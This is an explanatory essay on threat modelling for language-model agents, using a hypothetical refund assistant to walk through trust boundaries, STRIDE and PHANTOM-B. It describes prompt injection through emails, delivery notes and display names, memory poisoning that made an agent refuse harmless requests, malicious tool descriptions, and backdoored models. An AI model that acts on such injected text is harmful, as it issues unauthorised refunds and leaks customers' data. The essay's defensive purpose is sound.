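# Threat modelling AI systems on the assumption of adversarial input, and where it falls short

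## What threat modelling is and why it assumes hostile input

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, before anyone attacks a system, what could go wrong with it and what to do about that. Engineers at Microsoft were doing it for ordinary software by about 1999, and teams that build on AI models have since taken it up. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". These representations are drawings or descriptions, which people use because the system may not exist yet or may be too big to read through. The result is a threat model, a written account of what the team is protecting, from whom, where those people can act, and what the team does about it.

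Threat modelling for a system that contains an AI model often starts from the rule that any input to a component should be treated as if an attacker had written it. This rule predates AI and is narrower than it sounds.

### The basic terms

Suppose an online retailer runs a refund assistant. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that acts in steps by calling tools such as email, search or a payment service. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, keeps notes, issues refunds and writes replies.

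An asset is anything the company would mind losing. OWASP, a volunteer organisation that publishes guidance on application security, describes assets as the things an attacker would be interested in. The company's main asset is its money, followed by its order records, which hold names and addresses. The adversary is whoever goes after an asset, perhaps a buyer who wants a refund and the goods as well, or a thief who has never bought anything from the company. A threat here means an event. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines it as "an action that can cause harm", and adds that some people in security use the same word for the attacker, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

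A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put something in or get something out. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has nearly the same definition. The assistant's attack surface includes its inbox. It also includes its replies, since a reply can reveal one customer's address to another, and its notes, if customers' words end up in them.

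A trust boundary is a place where data passes between parts of a system that the company trusts to different degrees. An email crosses one when it arrives from the public internet, and a refund request crosses another when it goes from the assistant to the payment service. A team finds these boundaries by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data moving between them.

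### Four questions

Most current methods follow four questions that Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What will we do about it? Did we do a good job? Much of his commentary, *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024), is about how teams go wrong when they reword the questions.

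The wording "working on" is deliberate, because it focuses the team on the piece in front of it. Asking what the team is building tends to bring in the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change. For the company above, the piece might be this month's change, which lets the assistant issue refunds when before it could only recommend them.

The second question avoids the word "threat" so that people can answer without first defining it, and so that executives and programmers can both take part. Specialists have more structured ways to search for answers, such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack. The options for the third question are to reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else, and sometimes it is best to drop the feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents that nobody looks at again.

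There is a small disagreement about the fourth question. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, with beginners in mind, asks whether the team did a good *enough* job. Shostack, who signed it, sees the benefit but thinks the softer wording draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years.

None of the four questions mentions an attacker, and the Manifesto even warns against "exaggerating attention on adversaries, assets, or techniques". Security people add the assumption of hostile input to the second question because it makes that question much easier to answer. Instead of guessing who might write to the refund assistant and why, the team can go to each boundary and ask what the worst possible message could do. But the assumption also biases the search toward harms that someone deliberately causes by sending input across a boundary.

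### Where the rule comes from

Its oldest precursor was a rule for telegraph ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military cryptography. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives them in English. The second is that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble, so security must rest entirely on a key that its owners can change. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". For the refund assistant, this means planning for an attacker who has read the company's instructions to the model, knows which model it is, and has practised on a copy.

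Saltzer and Schroeder wrote *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for an era when many people shared one large machine. Its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, two of which matter most here. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, so designers need a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the privileges needed to do the job. If complete mediation fails somewhere, least privilege limits how much the attacker gains.

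*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

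Hardy argues that no line of the compiler was wrong. The compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and could not specify which it was using for each file. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Forbidding output to other directories would break legitimate uses. Checking for the billing file's name would protect only one of several sensitive files, and someone would have to extend the check for each new one. Hardy instead proposed that the user replace the file name with a token that both identifies the file and carries permission to write to it. "Confused deputy" has since become the name for any privileged component that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

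By the end of the 1980s, the assumption of hostility appeared in internet standards in almost its modern form. *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (Braden, 1989) set out what software on a networked computer has to do. One passage, available online as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Robustness Principle*, recommends assuming that the network is full of malevolent entities whose packets are designed to have "the worst possible effect". This advice appears beside the maxim to be liberal in what one accepts, and there is some tension between the two. Today's standard advice to programmers drops that maxim. MITRE's *CWE-20*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends "Assume all input is malicious" and advises accepting only input that strictly conforms to a specification.

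Zero trust architecture applies the same idea inside the organisation. Companies used to defend the edge of their network and trust whatever was already inside, so an attacker who got past the edge could move about freely. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where everyone beyond the security checkpoint is trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting. The network is "viewed as compromised", so the system checks each request afresh, even one from inside, and grants only the least privilege it needs. For an agent this is the most useful of the inherited ideas, because so much of what an agent takes in, such as its own notes or the company's order database, comes from inside.

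### The rule, and how it differs from reliability

Stated precisely, the rule has two ingredients. Let *A* be the set of all inputs that an attacker could write, change or choose at a given boundary, with whatever access that attacker has. Let *P* be a property that the team has written down, such as "the company never refunds more than the customer paid". Then the rule is:

*P* must hold for every *x* in *A*.

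Reliability engineers ask for something else. They take the inputs that turn up in normal use, with their normal frequencies, and require that

Pr(failure), for *x* drawn from normal use, is below some small number.

The first is a claim about every member of a set and the second is about an average, so a system can do very well on one and fail the other.

A form can be reliable by any normal standard and still contain a way around its checks. Suppose the company's refund form asks for a four-letter reference, and a programmer has left in one test code that switches off the check on the amount. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible references. If ordinary requests are spread evenly over them, the chance that any one request uses the test code is about 0.0002 per cent. At a thousand requests a day, the company would expect this to happen by accident about once every fifteen months. A tester who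 tried 100,000 references at random would have about an 80 per cent chance of missing the fault.

An attacker who knows the code succeeds on the first attempt. One who does not know it but can submit a request every second will try the whole list in a little over five days. If there were ten such codes and the company found and removed nine, the failure rate in normal use would fall by 90 per cent, but an attacker who knew the tenth would still succeed on the first attempt.

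Saltzer and Schroeder use the same count of four-letter combinations for passwords to illustrate the work factor, the effort needed to get round a defence. They allow that four letters might be adequate if an attacker has to type each guess at a terminal. They took the idea from the protection of physical premises and thought it applied only imperfectly to computers. Still, it is a reminder that "for every *x*" is an ideal. In practice, teams often settle for making the bad *x* too hard to find, and the defence then depends on their estimate of the attacker's resources.

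The same authors explain why the stricter demand, preventing all unauthorised use, is so hard to meet. It is "a negative kind of requirement", so proving that a system meets it requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Ordinary use does not reveal the flaws, because ordinary users do not try the improper paths. The authors also observe that many systems of the time had enough features to prevent mistakes that any breach was probably deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim that such systems provided any security.

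### What a language model application does with its input

The older rule developed around programs that take a file name or a number and do something definite with it. Language model applications work differently, and the refund assistant is a typical example.

A language model takes in a single sequence of text, called its context window, and produces more text. When an email arrives, an ordinary program around the model assembles that sequence from the company's instructions, a description of the available tools, the email and any notes from earlier cases. If the model's output names a tool and gives the details to pass to it in an agreed format, the program treats the output as a tool call. The program might look up order 5512 and add the result to the end of the context window. The model then runs again on the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the model produces a refund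 call, a reply, or both.

The model only produces text and has no access to the bank. Conventional software turns that text into a payment using the company's credentials.

So the customer's words and the company's instructions sit in the same sequence. Developers mark which part is which, but models do not reliably separate instructions from data. MITRE advises programmers who combine data from several sources to validate it after combining it, since pieces that pass individually can break the rules together. A context window combines all its inputs, and any of them may influence the model's output.

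The model's output therefore needs as much suspicion as its input. A customer might send an email claiming that the finance department has approved a $900 refund on a $40 order. If the model then requests a $900 refund and the payment service pays whatever amount is requested, the company's money is safe only as long as customers are honest. A payment service that first checks the amount against the order record protects the money regardless of what the email contains or how the model interprets it.

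The assistant has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. It uses the company's authority to pay while acting on the customer's request, and the text of a refund call does not record whether the company approved the $900 or the customer only asked for it. Hardy could read the compiler's code and trace how it handled a file name, but nobody can yet fully do that for a large language model.

### How the rule reached AI

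AI teams first met the rule to assume hostile input as a warning about training data. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, published in November 2019 by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues at Microsoft, gave guidance for security reviews of products that contain machine learning. It told teams to assume that an attacker had compromised both their training data and the provider of that data. It called data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the finished model misbehaves, the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it and so many teams trained on unvetted public data.

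In one of their cases, a company trains its models on oil futures prices that it collects from a well-known and reputable website. Attackers break into the website and can then feed the company any figures they like, without the training process detecting a change. Vetting the provider's honesty would not have protected the company, because the provider is honest throughout.

Most of the guidance consists of review questions, such as how you would know if somebody had tampered with your data, and whether you could trace a bad record back to where it entered and return to an earlier version of the model. Another question is whether the team has defined a well-formed input for its model, and what happens to inputs that do not fit. That was a sensible question in 2019 for a classifier that expects, say, an image of a fixed size, but it is much harder to answer for an assistant whose input is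 any email a customer might write.

Shostack replied within weeks in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Shostack was friendly and glad that Microsoft was still investing in the subject, but found the section on trust boundaries puzzling. Its advice seemed to amount to considering where training data comes from and noticing the boundaries there. Shostack asked why that is a change in how one views boundaries, "rather than ensuring that I track the full set". The question about training on user-supplied inputs, for example, reduces to whether the team drew a diagram that includes the training data.

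Shostack seems clearly right on the logic. Data from a website was crossing from less trusted hands to more trusted ones before anybody put it in a threat model, and a careful diagram would have shown this. But Marshall and colleagues were also writing for data scientists, whose skills, they note, seldom overlap with those of security engineers. Someone who thinks of a dataset as raw material may need to be told that it is an input, and that somebody else may have influenced its contents. That is a point about teaching, though, and Shostack's reading has a practical advantage. If AI only needs all its trust boundaries drawn, teams can start with the methods they have instead of waiting for a new theory.

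Two other complaints in the post still hold. The first is about an X-ray example in a companion Microsoft document. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* described an attacker who adds noise to a scan so that a model classes a healthy patient's image as abnormal, and stated that the attack needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the hospital's system and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write the altered image back into the clinical store. In the terms used earlier, the altered scan is a dangerous *x*, but whether it belongs to *A* depends on the attacker's access, which can only be determined from a diagram of the system.

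The other is that the questions barely covered bias. Of the eight review questions on harm to customers, Shostack counted three about trolling or bad publicity, which he attributed to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into offensive posts in 2016. Bias, such as a face recognition system working less well for some racial groups, can come from perfectly representative training data that nobody has tampered with, so assuming a hostile author does not help a team find it.

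### What the rule leaves alone

Most people who write to the refund assistant want their money back for a broken kettle. A company can believe this and still apply the rule in full, because the rule doesn't depend on how many inputs are hostile. It only forbids designs that rely on inputs being friendly. The assistant can still be polite to customers and pay nearly all of them, but its payment step must be safe even when an email is dishonest.

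The set *A* contains only what somebody could actually place at a boundary, so the rule does not require a team to assume that the attacker has unlimited powers. A team that makes *A* too large will spend its time defending the order database against people who cannot write to it. The opposite error is probably more common with agents. A team assumes the order database is safe because it is internal, and forgets that customers typed the delivery notes in it.

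Rose and colleagues say that the tenets of zero trust apply to work inside an organisation or with its partners, but not to anonymous public or consumer-facing processes, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on the public. The refund assistant's inbox is one of these processes. The company should ask customers to log in, since that establishes who is writing and which orders are theirs, but a login does not show that the email is safe for a model to read. A customer with a real account and a real order can still write anything in the message, or innocently paste in text that someone else wrote.

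## Drawing the system and deciding what to distrust

A team applies the rule about hostile input one boundary at a time, so it first needs a drawing that shows each boundary and who can write the data that crosses it. The refund assistant is small enough to describe in words instead.

### The refund assistant on paper

The harness is in the middle. It is the ordinary program that assembles the context window, sends it to the model and carries out the tool calls that come back. Customers are on the left, outside the company, and their emails arrive through the inbox. Three stores are below the harness: the order database, the refund policy documents and the notes saved from earlier cases. The refund service, the outgoing mail and the logs are on the right. The model's supplier is at the top, also outside the company. It runs the model on its own computers and rents out access to it.

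A first drawing would probably merge the harness and the model into one box labelled "the assistant". It would then have eight crossings.

| No. | What crosses | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers' emails, coming in | Anyone with an email address |
| 2 | Order records, coming in | The checkout and warehouse systems, and customers, who type their own names and delivery notes |
| 3 | Policy documents, coming in | Staff with editing rights, and anyone whose text they paste in |
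| 4 | Notes, going to the store and coming back | The model, and so anyone whose words influenced its output |
| 5 | Refund requests, going to the refund service | The same people as for 4 |
| 6 | Replies, going to customers | The same people as for 4 |
| 7 | Log entries, going out | The harness and the model, and customers, whose addresses and subject lines the logs record |
| 8 | The context window, going to the supplier, and the model's output, coming back | The supplier, anyone who influenced the training data, and anyone whose words are in the context window |

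Customers' words can turn up at every crossing, though they may reach the third only if someone pastes a complaint into the policy as an example. One label per store is too coarse for the order database, because the same record holds the amount paid, written by the checkout system, and the delivery note, written by the customer.

### Crossings that a first drawing misses

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical way to find the rest. Zhang, Li and colleagues drew a data flow diagram of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. At each boundary they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the step between the two. The last question is the useful one here, because "the assistant" is not a piece of code that anyone can inspect. Splitting it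 into harness and model reveals four more crossings.

At crossing 9, the harness pastes separate pieces of text into the context window. Suppose the company's instructions begin "You are helping", followed by the customer's display name. Customers choose their own display names, so a stranger can write inside the company's instructions. OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind, involving an input few people would think to list. It copied the name of the user's working folder into the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and a folder name can contain line breaks or invisible characters that disrupt the text around it.

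Crossing 10, the arrow to the notes store and back, can carry text from one case to a later one. A note that the model writes while handling one customer's email can enter the context window for the next customer. This risk is easy to miss in the diagram, which doesn't show time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) explains that the attack is also hard to spot afterwards, because planting the text looks like a normal write, using it looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted an invented policy rule in the agent's memory, and the agent then refused harmless requests in later sessions. One way to show this risk in the diagram is to draw the assistant twice and label the second copy "next week".

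Crossing 11 carries tool descriptions. The model can only use the refund service if the context window describes what the service does and what details it needs. If an outside payment company supplies that description, it writes into the context window before any customer does, and it may be able to change the text later. Inspecting the tool's interface would not show whether the tool is trustworthy. The test set in *Trust No Tool* (2026) includes matched pairs of tools, one harmless and one malicious, that look identical from outside. The threat model in *AGATE* (2026) gives tool descriptions no authority, so they cannot authorise an action.

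Crossing 12 is the model's output passing to a tool. The first drawing included it in crossing 5, which looks like one company program calling another. But a customer's email may have set the amount in that call, as with the $900 refund. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes the model as an "untrusted code generator". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating every tool call like a call between separate computer systems, by authenticating the caller, validating the details and limiting the call's effect.

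### Two published maps of the boundaries

Teams do not have to start from a blank page. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed fifty papers on agent security and its engineering foundations, and marked seven boundaries. These lie between:

1. the user and the agent
2. outside content and the agent
3. planning and execution
4. the agent and its tools
5. the running program and its host computer
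6. memory and future sessions
7. the supply chain and the organisation

Zhang and colleagues defined their five boundaries differently. Each guards one class of privileged operation and comes with one yes-or-no question. The last column below applies them to the refund assistant.

| Boundary | Privileged operation | Question | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | Building the prompt, writing to memory | Is this text safe to put among trusted instructions? | 4, 9, 10, 11 |
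| Value to execution | Running a command, loading an add-on | Is this value safe to hand over for execution? | 12 |
| Action to resource | Opening files and other resources | Does the action stay within its permitted area and size? | 2, 3 |
| Action to outside world | Network requests, logs, error messages | Is this safe to send out? | 6, 7, 8 |
| Caller to function | Entering a privileged function | May this caller use it? | 5 |

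The seven boundaries are better for deciding whom to distrust, because each has a party on either side. For checking the code, the five are better because each leads a programmer to particular lines. None of the seven is specifically about data leaving the system, so a team using only that list could overlook the logs. The five don't extend beyond the agent's own code, so they leave out the model's weights and most of the supply chain. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) uses only four boundaries, for prompts, tool calls, data and context. There is no correct number, and a team could reasonably draw the system with one list and check it with another.

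Researchers have given some of these boundaries far more attention than others. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 17 dealt with outside content reaching the agent and only two with the supply chain. The reviewers also compared 12 defence systems and found that none explicitly protected the integrity of memory, so a company may have trouble finding a ready-made control for crossing 10.

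To test the five boundaries, Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 security advisories (public notices of a flaw and its fix) that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 whose fix they could not trace and 26 that involved no code their tools could scan, which left 446. They used the 229 published before 1 April to write 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, two tools that search source code for risky patterns. They then tried the rules once on the 217 later advisories, which they had not looked at while writing the rules.

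With its standard rules, Semgrep detected 47 of the 217 later flaws (21.7 per cent), and adding the new rules raised this to 145 (66.8 per cent). CodeQL rose from 30 (13.8 per cent) to 163 (75.1 per cent). The researchers used a generous measure of detection, counting any warning in a file that the fix later changed, even if the warning concerned something else in that file.

But the new rules also produced many false alarms. On OpenClaw's code as it stood in June, each tool with the new rules produced about 3,500 warnings or more. A single reviewer checked 25 warnings from each tool and judged three of each 25 correct, or 12 per cent. The sample was spread across the rules, and the rules that fired most often contributed no correct warnings, so the share of correct warnings overall may be lower.

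The study cannot establish whether the drawing caused the improvement, because the researchers wrote every rule after reading past flaws in the same program and might have done about as well without a diagram. They also studied only one agent. Their results do show that code at these boundaries has recurring faults that rules for ordinary web software mostly miss. The new rules did worst where faulty code looks exactly like correct code, as when a list of forbidden commands lacks an entry. They caught 37.5 per cent of those flaws with Semgrep and half with CodeQL. Finding the rest requires a written record of what the list was supposed to contain.

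### Do ordinary diagrams suffice?

Both maps grow out of the data flow diagram, an old kind of drawing, and practitioners disagree about whether it still works. In *PHANTOM-B*, which is mainly a checklist of threats to language models, Shostack (2026) writes that data flow diagrams "don't even require extension" to cover these models. The paper's example has a client, a front end, the software that runs the model, and a file of weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, all drawn in the usual way.

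Leath and Huang (2026) take the opposite view in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. They argue that boundaries are fixed in conventional software, while an agent's are "dynamic and defined by the LLM's behavior at runtime". One message might lead a model to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the results to an outside address, and each action crosses a different boundary. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that analysts must follow the whole chain of interactions during execution, because examining components and interfaces in isolation is not enough.

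Leath and Huang's evidence is a scan of a representative agent with five tools. The scan found 24 assets and 169 data flows. User input reached the model, and the model's output reached tools that could run commands and write files, with no check on the way. The agent also stored its conversations, so one successful attack could affect later ones. Leath and Huang built the scanner and are promoting it. These faults are serious, but the scanner found all of these paths by reading source code without running it, which rather undercuts the claim that the boundaries only form at run time.

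An agent can cross different boundaries, in a different order, each time it runs. The refund assistant has five tools: it can look up an order, search the policy, save a note, request a refund and send a reply. A drawing can show all five, but six tool calls allow 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, and some are harmful even though each step is permitted. For example, the assistant could look up a stranger's order and then leak the address in a reply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent that looks up an employee, reads a payroll record and changes a bank account, in steps that each look harmless. A team therefore has to inspect each arrow in its drawing and also trace paths across it, such as from crossing 1 to 2 to 6.

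Shostack's position holds as long as the team can list the tools in advance. It is weaker for an agent that can install add-ons or write and run its own programs, because the team can't draw every arrow in the diagram beforehand. They can then only draw a boundary around the agent, based on things like the computer it runs on and the credentials it has.

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "trust boundary". *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes a defence whose "trust boundary" expands during a run, but uses the term for the information the defence relies on when it judges a tool call. This information starts with the user's request. As the agent reads web pages or files, a small model picks out whatever the task needs and adds it, which doesn't move any line on a data flow diagram.

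Admitting that data flow diagrams need extending for AI systems concedes little. *Modeling Systems*, an O'Reilly textbook chapter, says the diagrams have no formal standard for their shapes, and it adds three of its own. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* uses an ordinary diagram for a medical application. Even Dandy, at Shostack's own firm, grants in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that the boundaries are "fuzzier" with language models, but keeps the same four questions.

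### Deciding whom to trust

Once the crossings are numbered, the team has to decide which components to trust. In security, trusting a component means relying on it, so that the system's protection fails if the component does. Engineers call the set of these components the trusted computing base. Most threat models also limit their scope by assuming that attackers cannot get at the trusted components.

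Recent threat models differ widely in what they treat as untrusted. Besides those of Zhang and Lu, Deng and colleagues, and Dehghantanha, two defence papers make a useful contrast. *Trident* (2026) divides an agent's work among three models and trusts none of them. In *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues try to locate the words in the context window that led to a tool call.

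| Threat model | The user | Tools and services | The model | Attacks it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Lu | Trusted | Trusted, though the data they hold may be hostile | Its provider is trusted | Dishonest users, malicious tools or services |
| *Trident* | Trusted | Trusted, along with declared fields such as the sender recorded by the mail server | Output untrusted, but attackers cannot change the weights | Dishonest users, false sender records, altered weights |
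| Gao and colleagues | Trusted | Untrusted | "Honest but vulnerable" | Dishonest users, direct tampering with the agent |
| Deng and colleagues | Possibly hostile on a shared system | Add-ons and outside content untrusted | Weights trusted | Poisoned weights, theft of the model, social engineering outside the system |
| Dehghantanha | Input untrusted | Output untrusted | Weights relied on, output untrusted | Mostly deliberate sabotage by insiders |

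The first column matters most for the refund assistant. In papers that trust the user, the user is generally a person instructing their own agent. The refund assistant's messages come from customers, who may be dishonest. If the company used Zhang and Lu's design and treated the customer as the user, its starting point for trust would be an email that a thief may have written.

The company should therefore count itself as the user, with a standing instruction to settle refund requests under its refund policy, and treat every email as data. The email would still determine much of what the system does. *Trident* sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content, and concludes that for one like "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always tell the user's intention from an attacker's. The company's instruction leaves less to the email, because the refund policy limits which orders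 qualify and for how much.

Filtering by relevance would not solve the problem either, because a false claim that finance approved a $900 refund is entirely about the user's task. Zhang and Lu expect injected instructions to stand out because they typically pull the agent away from that task, which this claim does not do.

Trusting tools puts crossing 11 out of scope because it assumes that no description is malicious. Trusting the sender field is a smaller assumption, but it can still miss an attack, since a thief who has taken over a customer's mailbox sends emails with an accurate sender field. Dehghantanha does count a hijacked service of this kind among the attackers.

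An "honest but vulnerable" agent does not set out to break the rules but may follow malicious text by mistake. *Agentao* (2026) uses a slightly wider definition, in which the model is an unreliable decision-maker that may also misunderstand a policy or choose an unsafe action with no attacker involved. Neither definition covers a model that somebody has trained to misbehave when a certain phrase appears. The company cannot rule that out by inspecting the weights, and it does not have the weights of a rented model. Trusting the supplier at crossing 8 may be the only practical choice, but the threat model should record it as an assumption so that someone reconsiders it when the company changes supplier.

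Many designs skip this step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems that let users control what an agent may do. Six had no stated threat model. Ten treated the agent as well-meaning but fallible. Six treated outside tools as adversaries, while some of the others explicitly trusted them. Only one distrusted the company that provides the agent.

Designers who don't specify which sources a system should trust tend to let it trust the wrong ones. Chu ranks the sources of instructions in a typical deployment, with the developer first, then the operator and the user, and the surrounding environment last. Many implementations nevertheless give text from the environment as much weight as instructions from higher-ranked sources, a failure that Chu calls "principal trust inversion". In the refund assistant, a delivery note would override the refund policy.

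A sensible starting point for this system is to trust the amount-paid field in the order records, the refund service's own code and, provisionally, the supplier. Everything else that reaches the harness, including the model's output, needs checking before anything valuable depends on it.

### Signs of a bad drawing

The easiest fault to spot in a drawing is a lack of trust boundaries. Without them, it shows where data goes but not where to be suspicious. Shostack recalls a student on a training course who called a language model's diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries and the class had discussed why they matter.

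Another bad sign is a single box for "the AI", which hides crossings 9 to 12. A team can test for this by asking which component should stop a $900 refund on a $40 order. If the team can only answer "the AI", the box needs splitting into the harness, the model and each tool.

The drawing may also lack arrows for the system's output. The refund assistant sends text to customers, to whoever reads the logs and to the supplier, and any of it could include somebody's address. Output can also return as input. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw wrote untrusted message headers into logs that a language model later read. If staff ask the refund assistant to summarise its own logs, crossing 7 becomes another way for untrusted text to reach the model.

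## Listing what can go wrong at each component

With twelve numbered crossings on the drawing, the team can go through the refund assistant part by part and ask what could go wrong at each. Working from memory, the team would probably list only attacks that had been in the news. A checklist helps it think of others, and the usual one for ordinary software is STRIDE, which teams have used for more than 25 years.

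### STRIDE

Each letter stands for a kind of attack that breaks a property the system should have:

- Spoofing is pretending to be another person or program, which breaks authentication.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission, which breaks integrity.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise, so it usually comes down to missing records.
- Information disclosure is showing data to someone who should not see it.
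- Denial of service is making the system unavailable or too slow to use.
- Elevation of privilege is doing something without having permission to do it.

Which STRIDE letters apply depends on the shape in the data flow diagram. In the usual scheme, STRIDE-per-element, an outside party gets S and R, a data flow gets T, I and D, a data store gets T, R, I and D, and a process gets all six. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* applies the scheme to a medical assistant. The language model could reasonably be drawn as a data store, since its weights are a file, but then S and E would not apply. The paper treats it as a process, partly to keep those two letters. The refund assistant needs them too, since a $900 refund on a $40 order falls under E.

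The scheme produces many questions. The refund assistant has two outside parties (customers and the supplier), four processes (the harness, the model, the refund service and the outgoing mail), four stores (orders, policies, notes and logs) and twelve crossings. That makes 2×2 + 4×6 + 4×4 + 12×3 = 80 combinations of a part and a letter. The medical assistant's diagram, with 33 data flows, would have 167. Teams can shorten the work by skipping components inside a trust boundary, as the healthcare paper generally does, but for the refund assistant that would leave out the notes store.

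A variant called STRIDE-per-interaction instead examines each arrow together with the parts at both ends. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared the two methods using participants on a course, most of whom were new to secure design. The per-interaction teams did better, according to the summary in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024). The per-interaction method suits the refund assistant, whose drawing already has numbered arrows.

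The table below gives the threats that seem most worth recording, with the crossing where each one happens.

| Component | Letter | What could happen | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | S | A thief who has taken over a customer's mailbox asks for refunds on that customer's orders | 1 |
| Customers | R | A buyer denies having asked for a refund to a different card, and the company cannot prove it | 1 |
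| Order database | T | A customer types a false approval from the finance department into a delivery note | 2 |
| Policy documents | T | Someone with editing rights raises the refund limit | 3 |
| Notes store | T | A false rule from one customer's email gets into a note and affects later cases | 4, 10 |
| Harness | E | A customer's display name reads like one of the company's instructions | 9 |
| Tool descriptions | T | An outside payment company changes its description after the retailer has approved it | 11 |
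| Model | E | An email leads the model to request a $900 refund on a $40 order | 12 |
| Model | D | Someone sends thousands of very long emails and uses up the month's budget for the model | 1, 8 |
| Refund service | S | Another program on the company's network sends refund requests in the assistant's name | 5 |
| Refund service | R | The log shows that the assistant paid, but not which email led to the payment | 5, 7 |
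| Outgoing mail | I | A reply gives one customer another customer's address | 6 |
| Logs | I | Contractors who maintain the logs can read customers' addresses | 7 |
| Traffic with the supplier | I | A thief who breaks into the supplier reads order records in stored context windows | 8 |

Threats from the delivery note are hard to classify. Customers are allowed to type there, so it is debatable whether a malicious note counts as tampering. The team should record the threat under whichever STRIDE category led them to it and move on.

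The missing link between email and payment is easy to overlook because the log appears complete. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps in AP2, Google's protocol for agents that pay on people's behalf. When merchants share a payments platform that signs every request under its own name, the records identify the platform but not the merchant whose actions shaped the transaction.

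### Where the letters stop helping

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the company accepts returns for 60 days, when the policy allows 30. The reply is false and sounds official, but nobody has impersonated anyone, altered any data or gained unauthorised access. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) cites a real case that reached a Canadian tribunal, in which Air Canada's chatbot had committed the airline to refund terms it had not authorised.

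Suppose two customers send the same complaint about the same kettle, and only one gets a refund. The logs contain both exchanges in full, but no one at the company can say why the outcomes differ. The closest STRIDE category is repudiation, which doesn't fit because no one is denying what they did.

Over-reliance is even harder to find from a diagram. The company might have a clerk approve every refund above $100. After a few weeks of sensible requests, the clerk stops opening the order records, and the approval step no longer protects anything even though it is still on the diagram.

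An analyst could stretch the tampering category to cover the false reply, as a kind of damage to the refund policy. But the analyst would have to think of the problem first, which is what the checklist is supposed to help with. The healthcare paper puts over-reliance out of scope and assumes that the model's outputs are trustworthy, a strong assumption for a system that answers patients' questions.

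In Microsoft's list for triaging AI flaws, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) included only deliberate attacks, even though the research behind it also covered accidents. Microsoft has since changed its approach. Its February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, recommends treating over-reliance, bias and persuasive but wrong answers as seriously as technical failures.

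### PHANTOM-B

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 to do for language models what STRIDE does for ordinary software. Its name is an acronym for eight items, which the table below phrases as questions about the refund assistant.

| Item | A question for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | What could the text of an email or delivery note get the model to do? |
| Hallucination | What happens if a reply cites a returns policy that does not exist? |
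| Anthropomorphization | Are we counting on the model to feel bound by the words "never overpay"? |
| Non-explainability | Could we tell a customer why we refused a refund? |
| Training issues | What do we know about the supplier's training data, including accidental faults in it? |
| Over-reliance | Which refunds go out without anyone looking at them? |
| Missing security engineering | Have we done the ordinary work, such as applying STRIDE to the refund service? |
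| Biases | Do customers who write in poor English get fewer refunds? |

Hallucination, non-explainability and over-reliance cover the three problems that STRIDE missed. Shostack points out that the company has to supply the explanations. A model asked to justify an earlier decision will produce a plausible account, which may have little to do with how it reached the decision.

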